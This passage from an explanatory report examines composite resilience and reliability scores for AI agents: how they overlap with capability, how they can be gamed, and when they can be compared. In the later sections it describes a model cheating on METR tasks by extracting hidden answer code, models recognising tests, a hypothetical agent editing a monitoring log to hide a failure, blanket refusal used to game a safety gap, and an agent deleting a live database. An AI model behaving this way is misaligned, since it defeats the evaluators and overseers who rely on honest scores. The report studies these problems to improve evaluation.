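Even if the parts did correlate, the trait behind them might be general capability. In the tracker figures, accuracy alone accounts for about 84 per cent of the variation in overall reliability, although Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that reliability lags, because the correlation can be strong even if reliability rises only slightly as accuracy increases.

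Most of the overlap with accuracy comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each span only 0.15. The three parts have equal weights, but predictability produces about 70 per cent of the variation in the total. Averaging only consistency and robustness would reduce the correlation with accuracy from 0.92 to 0.55.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models of the time on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge into one capability score per model. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation in the results as possible, which came to 70.8 per cent. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability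 score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
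| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely related to capability as capability tests are to each other. The more capable models were also more sycophantic, so a safety score that averaged ETHICS with the sycophancy test would have combined one part that rises with capability and another that falls.

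The models in that analysis are now old, and the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. The Brier score's strong correlation with accuracy is more likely to last, because the score combines a term for calibration with another that depends heavily on how often the model is right. The correlation was 95.5 per cent across language models and 98.5 per cent across image classifiers. Ren and colleagues consider the score useful for comparing ways of calibrating one model, but highly misleading for comparing different models. The Princeton composite compares different models, and its predictability part is a Brier score.

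Suppose two agents each state a confidence of 80 per cent on every task. The first succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks and has a predictability of 0.84, while the second succeeds at 30 per cent and has a predictability of 0.54. Neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, and the difference in predictability comes entirely from how often they succeed.

Switching to a pure measure of calibration might not help, because calibration and accuracy have a correlation of 0.91 in the tracker figures. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.201 between one such measure and accuracy across language models. The likely reason for the higher figure in the tracker is overconfidence, which was severe for almost every agent on τ-bench. When agents of all abilities report fairly high confidence, the weakest ones overstate their accuracy the most, so calibration improves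 almost automatically as accuracy rises. Discrimination is less affected, with a correlation of 0.53. If it replaced the Brier score in the overall formula, the total would have a correlation of about 0.71 with accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is not redundant with accuracy. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks, so its outcome consistency is 1 and its owner can send the rest to a person. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04 and its owner has to check everything.

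Some of the published scores show similar reliability for agents with very different accuracy. An agent with 27.6 per cent accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.76, while one with 52.8 per cent has 0.73. The contrast is larger on GAIA alone, where Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents that both score 0.82 for reliability, with accuracies of 76.2 and 25.7 per cent. The correlation between accuracy and reliability on GAIA is about 0.76, so how much the two overlap also depends on the tasks.

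The overlap therefore seems large but not complete. It wouldn't make a resilience score wrong, since more capable systems may cope better when conditions change, but a buyer who already knows a system's accuracy would learn little from the score. As with effective robustness, a tester could report only what remains after allowing for capability, though that number would be smaller and noisier. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, because they found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would overlap with it. The same advice applies to resilience scores, for each part as well as the total.

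### Average service under stated disturbances

Interpreting the score as a measure of service rather than a trait avoids most of these difficulties. The score is then an average of what a system delivers under a known mix of disturbances. Resistance, recovery and adaptation don't have to correlate, because they matter only through their effect on service.

Suppose one agent maintains 95 per cent of full service when a tool fails and 60 per cent during an attack, while another maintains 80 per cent in both cases. If 70 per cent of disturbances are tool failures and the rest are attacks, the first agent averages 84.5 per cent and is the better choice. If half are attacks, it averages 77.5 per cent and is the worse choice. Both rankings are correct, and they would contradict each other only if they were taken to show which agent is more resilient in general. On this reading, there is also no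 contradiction in the two kinds of orchard agent switching rank when the disturbance changed from lost apples to greedy bots.

Area scores fit best, but the usual ones need the same reference level for every system to compare how much service each delivers. The integral indicator of Moskalenko and colleagues gives the share of normal service that a system keeps, so a system that delivers little service can still score high. The Princeton robustness metrics have the same problem. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness of 0.98 but an accuracy of only 20.5 per cent.

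This reading also rules out separate points for resistance, recovery and adaptation. A quick recovery already increases the area under the curve, and a useful adaptation increases it at the next disturbance, so extra points for either would count the same service twice. The Cloud Security Alliance's three-pillar total therefore can't be an average of service, whatever tests eventually support it.

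The mix is hard to specify. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. To use this definition, an engineer needs to know what counts as failure and what demands the system will meet. Rabanser and colleagues argue that neither is settled yet for AI agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction while the software around them keeps changing. They present their metrics as a working substitute until the field agrees on those definitions.

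That objection is strong for a general rating of a general-purpose agent. It is weaker for one hospital's appointment system, where the staff may have records of every outage in the past three years. They could estimate how often each kind of disturbance happens, run the tests in those proportions, and get an average that is meaningful for their system. New attacks won't appear in the records, so the result should come with a list of the disturbances it covers.

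An average also treats a hundred small failures the same as one large failure if they remove the same total amount of service. A deleted patient file may barely reduce service that day but do a great deal of harm later. To include such harm in the score, the hospital would have to decide how bad a deleted file is compared with a missed appointment.

### An index for a decision

Weighing different harms against each other turns the score into an index. The weights in a cost-of-living index are justified because they reflect how much households spend on rent, food and fuel. An AI resilience index needs a similar reason for its weights, which can come from the decision it is used to make.

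Suppose a company expects to lose £2,000 for each hour a system is down and £100 for each hour an engineer spends repairing it. One system would be down for 10 hours a year and need 100 hours of repair work, at a total cost of £30,000. Another would be down for 14 hours but need only 5 hours of repair work, which makes it cheaper at £28,500. If a different company loses £4,000 per hour of downtime, the same systems would cost it £50,000 and £56,500, so the first would be cheaper. These weights are facts about the companies, and an accountant can check them against later bills.

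Equal weights have no such basis. Rabanser and colleagues use them as a default and tell users to change them or leave parts out. They give the example of a brainstorming tool, where consistency may be a fault because a tool that always produces the same ideas is of little use. An index for buyers of such tools might give consistency zero or even negative weight. Consistency deserves a large weight in a system that writes and installs code automatically. A number published for everyone is therefore an index in this sense only if its users face similar decisions.

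The weights also depend on whether people review the system's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant when somebody checks its work, but is unacceptable when it acts alone. The same test results should therefore produce different index values for the two uses. For an agent that acts alone, a minimum for each part may suit better than any weighting, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set such minimums before an agent leaves its trial stage.

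Calling a composite score an index doesn't remove the need to test it. Its parts may measure the wrong things even if the weights are sensible. For example, if an agent's "recovery time" mostly reflects how quickly the tester switched off a fault, no choice of weights will make it predict repair costs.

### What evidence would validate a score?

AI benchmarks often come without much evidence that they measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many of the properties the benchmarks were meant to measure had no clear or agreed definition. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers define the property, measure only that property, and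 explain why the test is evidence of it.

Measuring resilience alone is difficult. An agent may recover fully from a failed tool and then lose the point because it writes the date in the wrong format. A tester can detect such cases by reading a sample of failures, or by checking that the agent passes the same task when nothing goes wrong.

An easy early check is to damage a system on purpose. If a developer switches off an agent's automatic retries, its recovery score should fall, while its score for understanding reworded instructions should stay about the same. If both fall equally, or neither changes, the component scores don't measure what they are supposed to. Another team repeating the test should also get nearly the same score. Passing these checks would show that the score responds to the right changes in a laboratory, but not that it predicts anything about how the system performs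 in use.

Disaster researchers have compared their indices with real losses. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) checked five leading American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, against records of damage, deaths and official disaster declarations in the south-eastern United States.

| Outcome | Indices that explained it as theory predicted |
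|---|---|
| Damage | 4 of 5 |
| Deaths | 3 of 5 |
| Disaster declarations | 3 of 5 |

All five indices had a reasonable theory behind them, but that didn't guarantee they would work. An index could also work for one outcome and fail for another, so asking whether it was valid was too broad a question. The same is probably true of resilience scores for AI. A score that predicts how long systems are down might not predict how often they lose data.

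Rabanser and colleagues compare their metrics, after the fact, with three well-known incidents: a Replit coding agent deleted a live database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. For each, they name metrics that could have given a warning, and they conclude that testing would have identified all of these weaknesses before release. They didn't run the tests on those systems before the incidents, or check whether agents without incidents would have done better. With twelve metrics to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a known failure. In two of the three cases, the relevant metrics include safety, which the overall score leaves out, so a good score might have reassured the owners.

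To test whether a composite score has predictive value, researchers would fix the formula, score a large number of systems before deployment, and then record failures in use for months. Higher scores should go with fewer failures, smaller losses or faster repairs, depending on what the score is meant to predict. The score should also predict these outcomes better than accuracy alone does, since accuracy is easier to measure and usually already available, and better than any one of its components. If recovery time alone predicts outages as well as the composite does, the other measurements take extra work without improving the prediction.

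Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose one agent causes a serious failure in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another in 1 of every 500. Researchers would have to observe about 23,500 tasks with each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Companies that run agents at scale have that many tasks, but outsiders rarely see their records. The composite scores proposed so far rest mostly on simulations and benchmarks, which include far fewer tasks.

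Raw failure counts could be misleading even with enough data. A company may give its hardest work to the system with the best score, which may then fail most often. The company may also watch a low-scoring system more closely and catch its mistakes before they do harm. Researchers could adjust for the difficulty of the work and the amount of supervision if they recorded both. Where the risk is acceptable, it is better to assign similar tasks to different systems at random and supervise them all equally.

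## How could the score be raised without better resilience?

A resilience score that predicted failures well in a trial could stop predicting them once sales depended on the score. Developers would then look for the easiest way to raise it, and under several of the proposed formulas there are easier ways than making the system more resilient.

Developers can raise the score without improving resilience, either deliberately or by accident. A developer who switches off a useful feature before the baseline test and switches it back on afterwards is gaming the score. A developer who trains fifty versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score can inflate the result by accident, because this selection favours any version that happens to benefit from a flaw in the formula. Penalties might deter deliberate gaming, but only a better test helps with accidental inflation.

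### Lowering the baseline

A developer can raise a score that compares disturbed with normal performance by making normal performance worse. Suppose a system has an accuracy of 0.90 normally and 0.72 under a disturbance, so it keeps 80 per cent of its normal accuracy. If its developer cuts normal accuracy to 0.80 and leaves disturbed accuracy at 0.72, the system keeps 90 per cent, and the drop shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08. The area ratio of Moskalenko and colleagues and Princeton's robustness metrics would also rise, since both divide by the system's own normal performance. But if the disturbance is present a tenth of the time, the average accuracy users get falls from 0.882 to 0.792.

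A tester can also raise the score by choosing a lower baseline. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) applied a loss formula of this kind to people instead of AI systems. In one experiment, people chose chess moves with AI advice that became much worse after trial 20 of 30. Measured against trials 11 to 20, they kept 38.5 per cent of their performance. Measured against all of the first 20 trials, when their average performance was lower, they kept 44.3 per cent. Both calculations used the same data from after the change.

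For individual scores, Liu left out anyone whose baseline was below 0.30, because dividing by a very small number gives unstable results. A floor like this would stop a developer from lowering the baseline to almost nothing, but it wouldn't stop them from lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80.

The simplest remedy is to publish the absolute levels beside the ratio. This needs no extra testing, and a buyer who sees 0.80 and 0.72 next to a competitor's 0.90 and 0.72 can tell that the first system has the higher ratio only because its baseline is lower. The drawback is that absolute levels mostly reflect general ability, which the ratio was supposed to remove. Giving every system the same baseline, as in the 2025 orchard experiment, has a similar drawback.

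### Answers that no disturbance changes

A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe with and without a jailbreak, so its MLCommons Resilience Gap is 0. Publishing absolute safety levels alongside the gap doesn't reveal the problem, because the model's safety under attack is also perfect.

Refusing only some requests, at random, can also raise the score. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe responses to 5 per cent of hazardous prompts normally and 25 per cent under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. If its developer makes it refuse half of all requests at random, those rates fall to 2.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the gap halves to 10 points. The assistant is no better at recognising an attack, and it now refuses half of all harmless requests.

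Liu found a parallel in people who received faulty advice. In one study, 244 participants made 24 art judgments each, before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong in five cases. On those five, average accuracy fell from 0.512 to 0.340. Someone who ignored the AI would have lost no accuracy on them. But participants who held up better against the bad advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was right. The correlation was −0.419 for final accuracy on the misleading cases and −0.613 for the change in accuracy. The pattern was weaker among dermatologists doing a similar task.

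Liu concludes that resisting good and bad AI advice alike can look like resilience while destroying the benefit of the good advice, and recommends also reporting performance under normal conditions. For an AI system, this means adding cases where the system should answer or act. The tester then has to build a second set of tasks and decide which borderline requests the system should accept.

### Failing first and improving later

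The 2024 cooperative resilience score rewards improvement between disturbances, so a group of agents can raise its score by doing worse at first. A group that scores 0.9 on both of two disturbances gets 0.90 overall. If the same group scores only 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the second, its average falls to 0.7, but this is multiplied by 1.4 for the improvement, giving 0.98.

A developer could arrange this by leaving a safeguard off until the first disturbance has passed. Comparing the system with a copy saved at the start would not reveal this, because the copy's safeguard would also be off, and switching it on in the tested system would look like learning. A plain average of the two scores would remove the incentive, since the honest group would get 0.90 and the other 0.70. But real learning would then count only through later performance, so a test with two disturbances would undervalue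 a system whose learning helps it through the next twenty.

An agent can also raise its recovery rate by making harmless mistakes early in a task and correcting them. The invented agent that went wrong in only 10 per cent of its tasks recovered by itself in 9 per cent of all tasks. It could score 99 per cent by making a harmless mistake in each of its other tasks, such as opening the wrong file and closing it again, and then finishing the task. Even if the tester counted only tasks with errors, these added mistakes would raise the score from 90 to 99 per cent. The tester can prevent this by choosing the errors, as in SecondChance, but then has to measure separately how often the agent makes mistakes of its own.

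### Preparing for the test

Training a system on the test's disturbances can distort the score from any formula, because it changes the results that go into the formula. Suppose a tester announces ten faults, and a developer trains a system on them until it scores 0.95. On similar faults that were not in its training, it scores 0.70. If the tester replaces half of the announced faults with hidden ones, the score falls to 0.825. The difference of 0.25 between the two halves shows how much of the preparation failed to carry over to the hidden faults.

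Such training isn't necessarily gaming, because a hospital, for example, wants its system trained on the outages that occur there. But the score becomes misleading when a buyer takes it as evidence of how the system would handle other faults.

Singh, Nan and colleagues measured how much this sort of preparation can raise a score in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models. Keeping the training budget fixed, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results closely track the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500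 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what a developer would gain on the leaderboard itself. That is fair, but a resilience benchmark with a fixed list of faults would be more like ArenaHard than like a stream of new questions from the public.

When the disturbances are kept hidden, outsiders can't check whether they are realistic or whether they favour one vendor. Each round of testing also gives developers hints about them, so the tester has to keep inventing new ones.

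Staff can also prepare for the test. If the engineers of the invented system B wait at their desks during the test and repair it in 1 time unit instead of 10, its area ratio over 20 time units rises from 0.889 to 0.989. The higher score is accurate only for the hours when the buyer would have the same engineers on duty, so if they normally leave at six, it doesn't describe the service the buyer gets at night.

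Logging the time and length of every intervention would show the difference, and so would starting some disturbances without warning. The tester needs access to the vendor's internal systems to check the log, and vendors may not want to give it. Somebody also has to decide whether a routine update during the test counts as a repair.

### Resilience scores as training incentives

Developers might also use a resilience score to train a system, which would create many more chances to exploit flaws in the formula than a yearly test. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried an indirect version of this in a small version of the orchard, with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. They recorded 500 episodes of agents moving at random, removed apples halfway through each, and ranked the episodes by cooperative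 resilience. From this ranking they derived a reward function, a rule that gives more points for situations typical of the resilient episodes. They then trained new agents to earn those points, without giving them the resilience score itself.

Several versions scored high on resilience by being too cautious. They preserved the apples but ate few of them. Nobody had tried to game the score, but training led these versions to exploit the same weakness that a cheating developer might look for.

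The researchers therefore chose among 27 versions based on high resilience, high reward, rarely eating the last apple, and steady results. The chosen version combined the learned reward with an ordinary reward for eating apples. They tested it in longer episodes with three disturbances: a loss of apples, slower regrowth, and an agent that temporarily moved at random. Training had included only the loss of apples.

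Other measures of welfare did improve. The chosen agents ate more apples and had longer episodes than agents that moved at random, agents trained with PPO (a standard learning method) and agents trained with QMIX (a method for training teams). They ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not significantly higher than that of the QMIX agents. Results were similar over 50 episodes in a larger orchard with four agents and three trees.

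| Average result | Resilience-based training | PPO | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative resilience | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Apples eaten | 22.93 | 16.74 | 14.51 |
| Length of episode (maximum 2,000 steps) | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The gains in episode length and total reward over PPO were statistically significant, but the gain in the resilience score was not. So the training seems to have improved welfare more clearly than it improved the score.

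This supports resilience scores as incentives less than it appears to. The agents still earned points for eating apples, and the researchers had partly selected them for high rewards and for leaving the last apple alone. The learned reward also used features the researchers had designed using their knowledge of the orchard. The researchers report that these features don't automatically produce good behaviour without the resilience rankings, so the rankings probably contributed something. But the over-cautious versions suggest that a developer who selected on resilience alone could have ended up with agents that left plenty of apples on the trees but ate too few. Using several criteria avoids that, but someone then has to decide how much each one matters.

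### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a score by repeating the test and publishing only the best result. Suppose a system's true score is 0.75 and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the developer submits ten identical copies, the best result will average about 0.796. That gain of 0.046 is more than twice the 0.018 lead that put one household robot ahead of another.

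Singh and colleagues found that developers could test private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and see the results without having to publish them all. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models, and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage of submitting several variants, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

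LMArena points out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. A developer who publishes the better of two results still benefits from that noise.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report two different gains from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

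Collecting new votes removes the luck in a score, but not an advantage that comes from fitting a model to the voters' tastes. LMArena regards picking the best variant as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether the leaderboard measures what users need.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the current policy of the renamed leaderboard, Arena, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. If they later release a tested model, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by publishing every result permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

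A resilience benchmark could remove the effect of luck with just one extra run of the released version. Publishing all earlier attempts would also show how hard the developer had searched for a good result. But developers might then stop submitting early versions, whose faults are easiest to fix.

### When the system cheats

Sometimes the system itself cheats on the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the time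 horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which partly explains the very wide interval.

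Cheating can distort a resilience test just as it can distort a time horizon, which measures capability. An agent that has to restore a failed service might edit the monitoring log to hide the failure, and an area formula would then record a full recovery. Counting the attempt as a failure is safer for the buyer, although the agent might have been able to repair the service honestly. The tester should decide how to score cheating before the test and publish the rate of cheating beside the score. Somebody has to examine the agent's actions to find the cheating, which takes a lot of work, and any they miss will count as success. METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so two testers could find different rates for the same model.

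Outside testers have less reason than the developer to overlook such behaviour, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

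### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave more carefully during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Depending on the model, it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

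These figures show what models can do when asked directly, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The figures also depend on which model wrote the real conversations. This accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings, enough to change the ranking of the tested models. Li and colleagues did not measure whether a model acts differently after recognising a test.

Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to check whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.70. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.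 The signal may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

According to Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. This apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the newer model may recognise fewer tests or may just mention them less often. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

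None of this shows that models recover from faults better when they know that somebody is watching. But if a model did, no formula could correct for it, because every measurement from the test would be too high. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which is fairly easy. A more direct check is to introduce faults into a random share of real work and compare the results with the laboratory score. Because this affects real users, an operator might reasonably slow down a search tool for a few minutes, but not corrupt a patient's file.

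## When can two systems' scores be compared?

Two systems' scores can be compared directly only if six conditions match. Two vendors can apply the same formula honestly and still publish scores that can't be compared, for example if one cut off its system's search tool for an hour and the other slowed the tool down for a week.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Disturbances and their severity | The search tool fails on 5 per cent of calls in one test and 20 per cent in the other |
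| Observation window | One test lasts 10 time units and the other 40, enough to reverse the order of A and B |
| Unit of time | One recovery time is in seconds and the other in training batches |
| Baseline | One vendor divides by its own system's normal performance and the other by an industry average |
| System boundary | One score covers a model alone, and the other covers a model, its retry software and two engineers |
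| Permission to update | One vendor may retrain its system during the test and the other may not |

Severity needs a scale that doesn't depend on the system, such as the share of calls that fail. If the tester instead increases the disturbance until every system has lost 20 per cent of its performance, all of them get the same resistance score.

The choice of time unit alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent recovers from a failed tool in 20 steps of 3 seconds each, and another in 5 steps of 30 seconds each. The first takes four times as many steps but recovers in 60 seconds rather than 150. Readers can convert between steps and seconds if the average step length is published. Episodes are harder to convert because they vary in length, and some end early when the system fails, as the power-grid agent's did after a blackout.

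### A classifier, an agent and a patched model

Suppose a company is considering three products to sort its incoming email. The first is a frozen classifier. The second is an agent that stores a note whenever staff correct it, and the third is a hosted model that its developer patches every Friday. Each sorts 90 per cent of messages correctly until a large customer starts using a new order format, just after a Friday patch.

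The classifier falls to 70 per cent and stays there. The agent falls to 75 per cent and climbs steadily to 85 over the first week. The hosted model falls to 65 per cent and stays there until the next patch raises it to 88.

| Average share sorted correctly (%) | Classifier | Agent | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates blocked | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| Updates allowed, first week | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Updates allowed, 12 weeks | 70 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

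Each row is a fair comparison. The first compares resistance, and the last compares the service the company would get over 12 weeks. Comparing the hosted model's 86.1 with the agent's 75 would be misleading, but a buyer could easily do so if each vendor ran its own test.

Recovery times are harder to compare. The classifier has no way to recover while the new format is in use. The hosted model's recovery time depends largely on the day of the week the format arrives, because one that arrived on a Thursday might have been a problem for only a day. A tester could start the disturbance on random days of the week and report the average recovery time. To measure adaptation, a tester needs to compare the agent with a copy that has its original notes, and the hosted model with the version from before the patch. Customers often can't keep an old hosted version running, so the developer may have to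 make the second comparison.

Patches also limit how long a score stays valid. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the evidence for a reliability claim may expire when the model, its documents or its tools change, so they want developers to record every change and retest the affected parts. For the hosted model, that could mean new tests every week.

If a full test of a hosted model takes three weeks, the tester might measure resistance on one version and recovery on another, and the composite would then describe neither version. An agent that keeps notes has the same problem, because every correction changes its notes. The hosted model's developer can keep one version unchanged until the test is over, and the tester can restore the agent's same saved notes before each run.

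### One model on two harnesses

Changing the system boundary can greatly change a score even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9 per cent on another.

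The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
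| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 35.9 points when both are at maximum. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run with the best score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

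The harness also changed how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. Scores varied by 45 points across reasoning settings on the Standard harness but by only 3 on the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every published Astra run exceeded that.

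OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should succeed with the minimal interface, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models under the same conditions.

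Someone buying a product with these memory features needs to know how the whole product performs, but a score that depends on those features would mislead someone choosing a model to put into their own software without them. ARC Prize now reports both results separately and labels the harness.

Without those labels, readers can easily compare the wrong numbers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, also used in TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both systems used that harness, Astra's lead fell from 92.1 points to a still very large 54.9.

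A harness can also contain strategies for particular tasks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. A harness built around a published list of faults could raise a resilience score in the same way.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test resilience, but an agent that forgets what it has already tried would probably also have more trouble recovering when a tool fails. Resilience scores may therefore depend on the harness as much as ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

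### How much rankings vary

Even with the same boundary, a repeat of the test can give a different ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used more than 30,000 attempts at agent tasks to study which rankings would hold up. They use "scaffold" for what ARC Prize calls a harness. For ranking models on one benchmark, their formula is:

reliability = M ÷ [M + T ÷ n_t + S ÷ n_s + R ÷ (n_t × n_s)]

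M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, S is the variance from some doing better with particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds. A result near 1 means the ranking mostly reflects lasting differences between models.

Suppose M is 1, T is 4, S is 1 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.62. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the scaffold term would remain. Using six scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.80.

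Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (each a model with its scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most 0.097. Six of the nine benchmarks used only two scaffolds, so the estimates of scaffold effects are rough. Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings, which matters if a buyer requires a minimum score instead of choosing the highest-scoring system.

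A resilience benchmark that tests each model in only one harness may rank the complete products accurately but not the models themselves, and adding more faults wouldn't correct the model ranking.

Scores also vary between runs of the same system. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at software tasks by three models with two scaffolds. The estimated success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. Small differences early in an attempt led agents to different strategies later.

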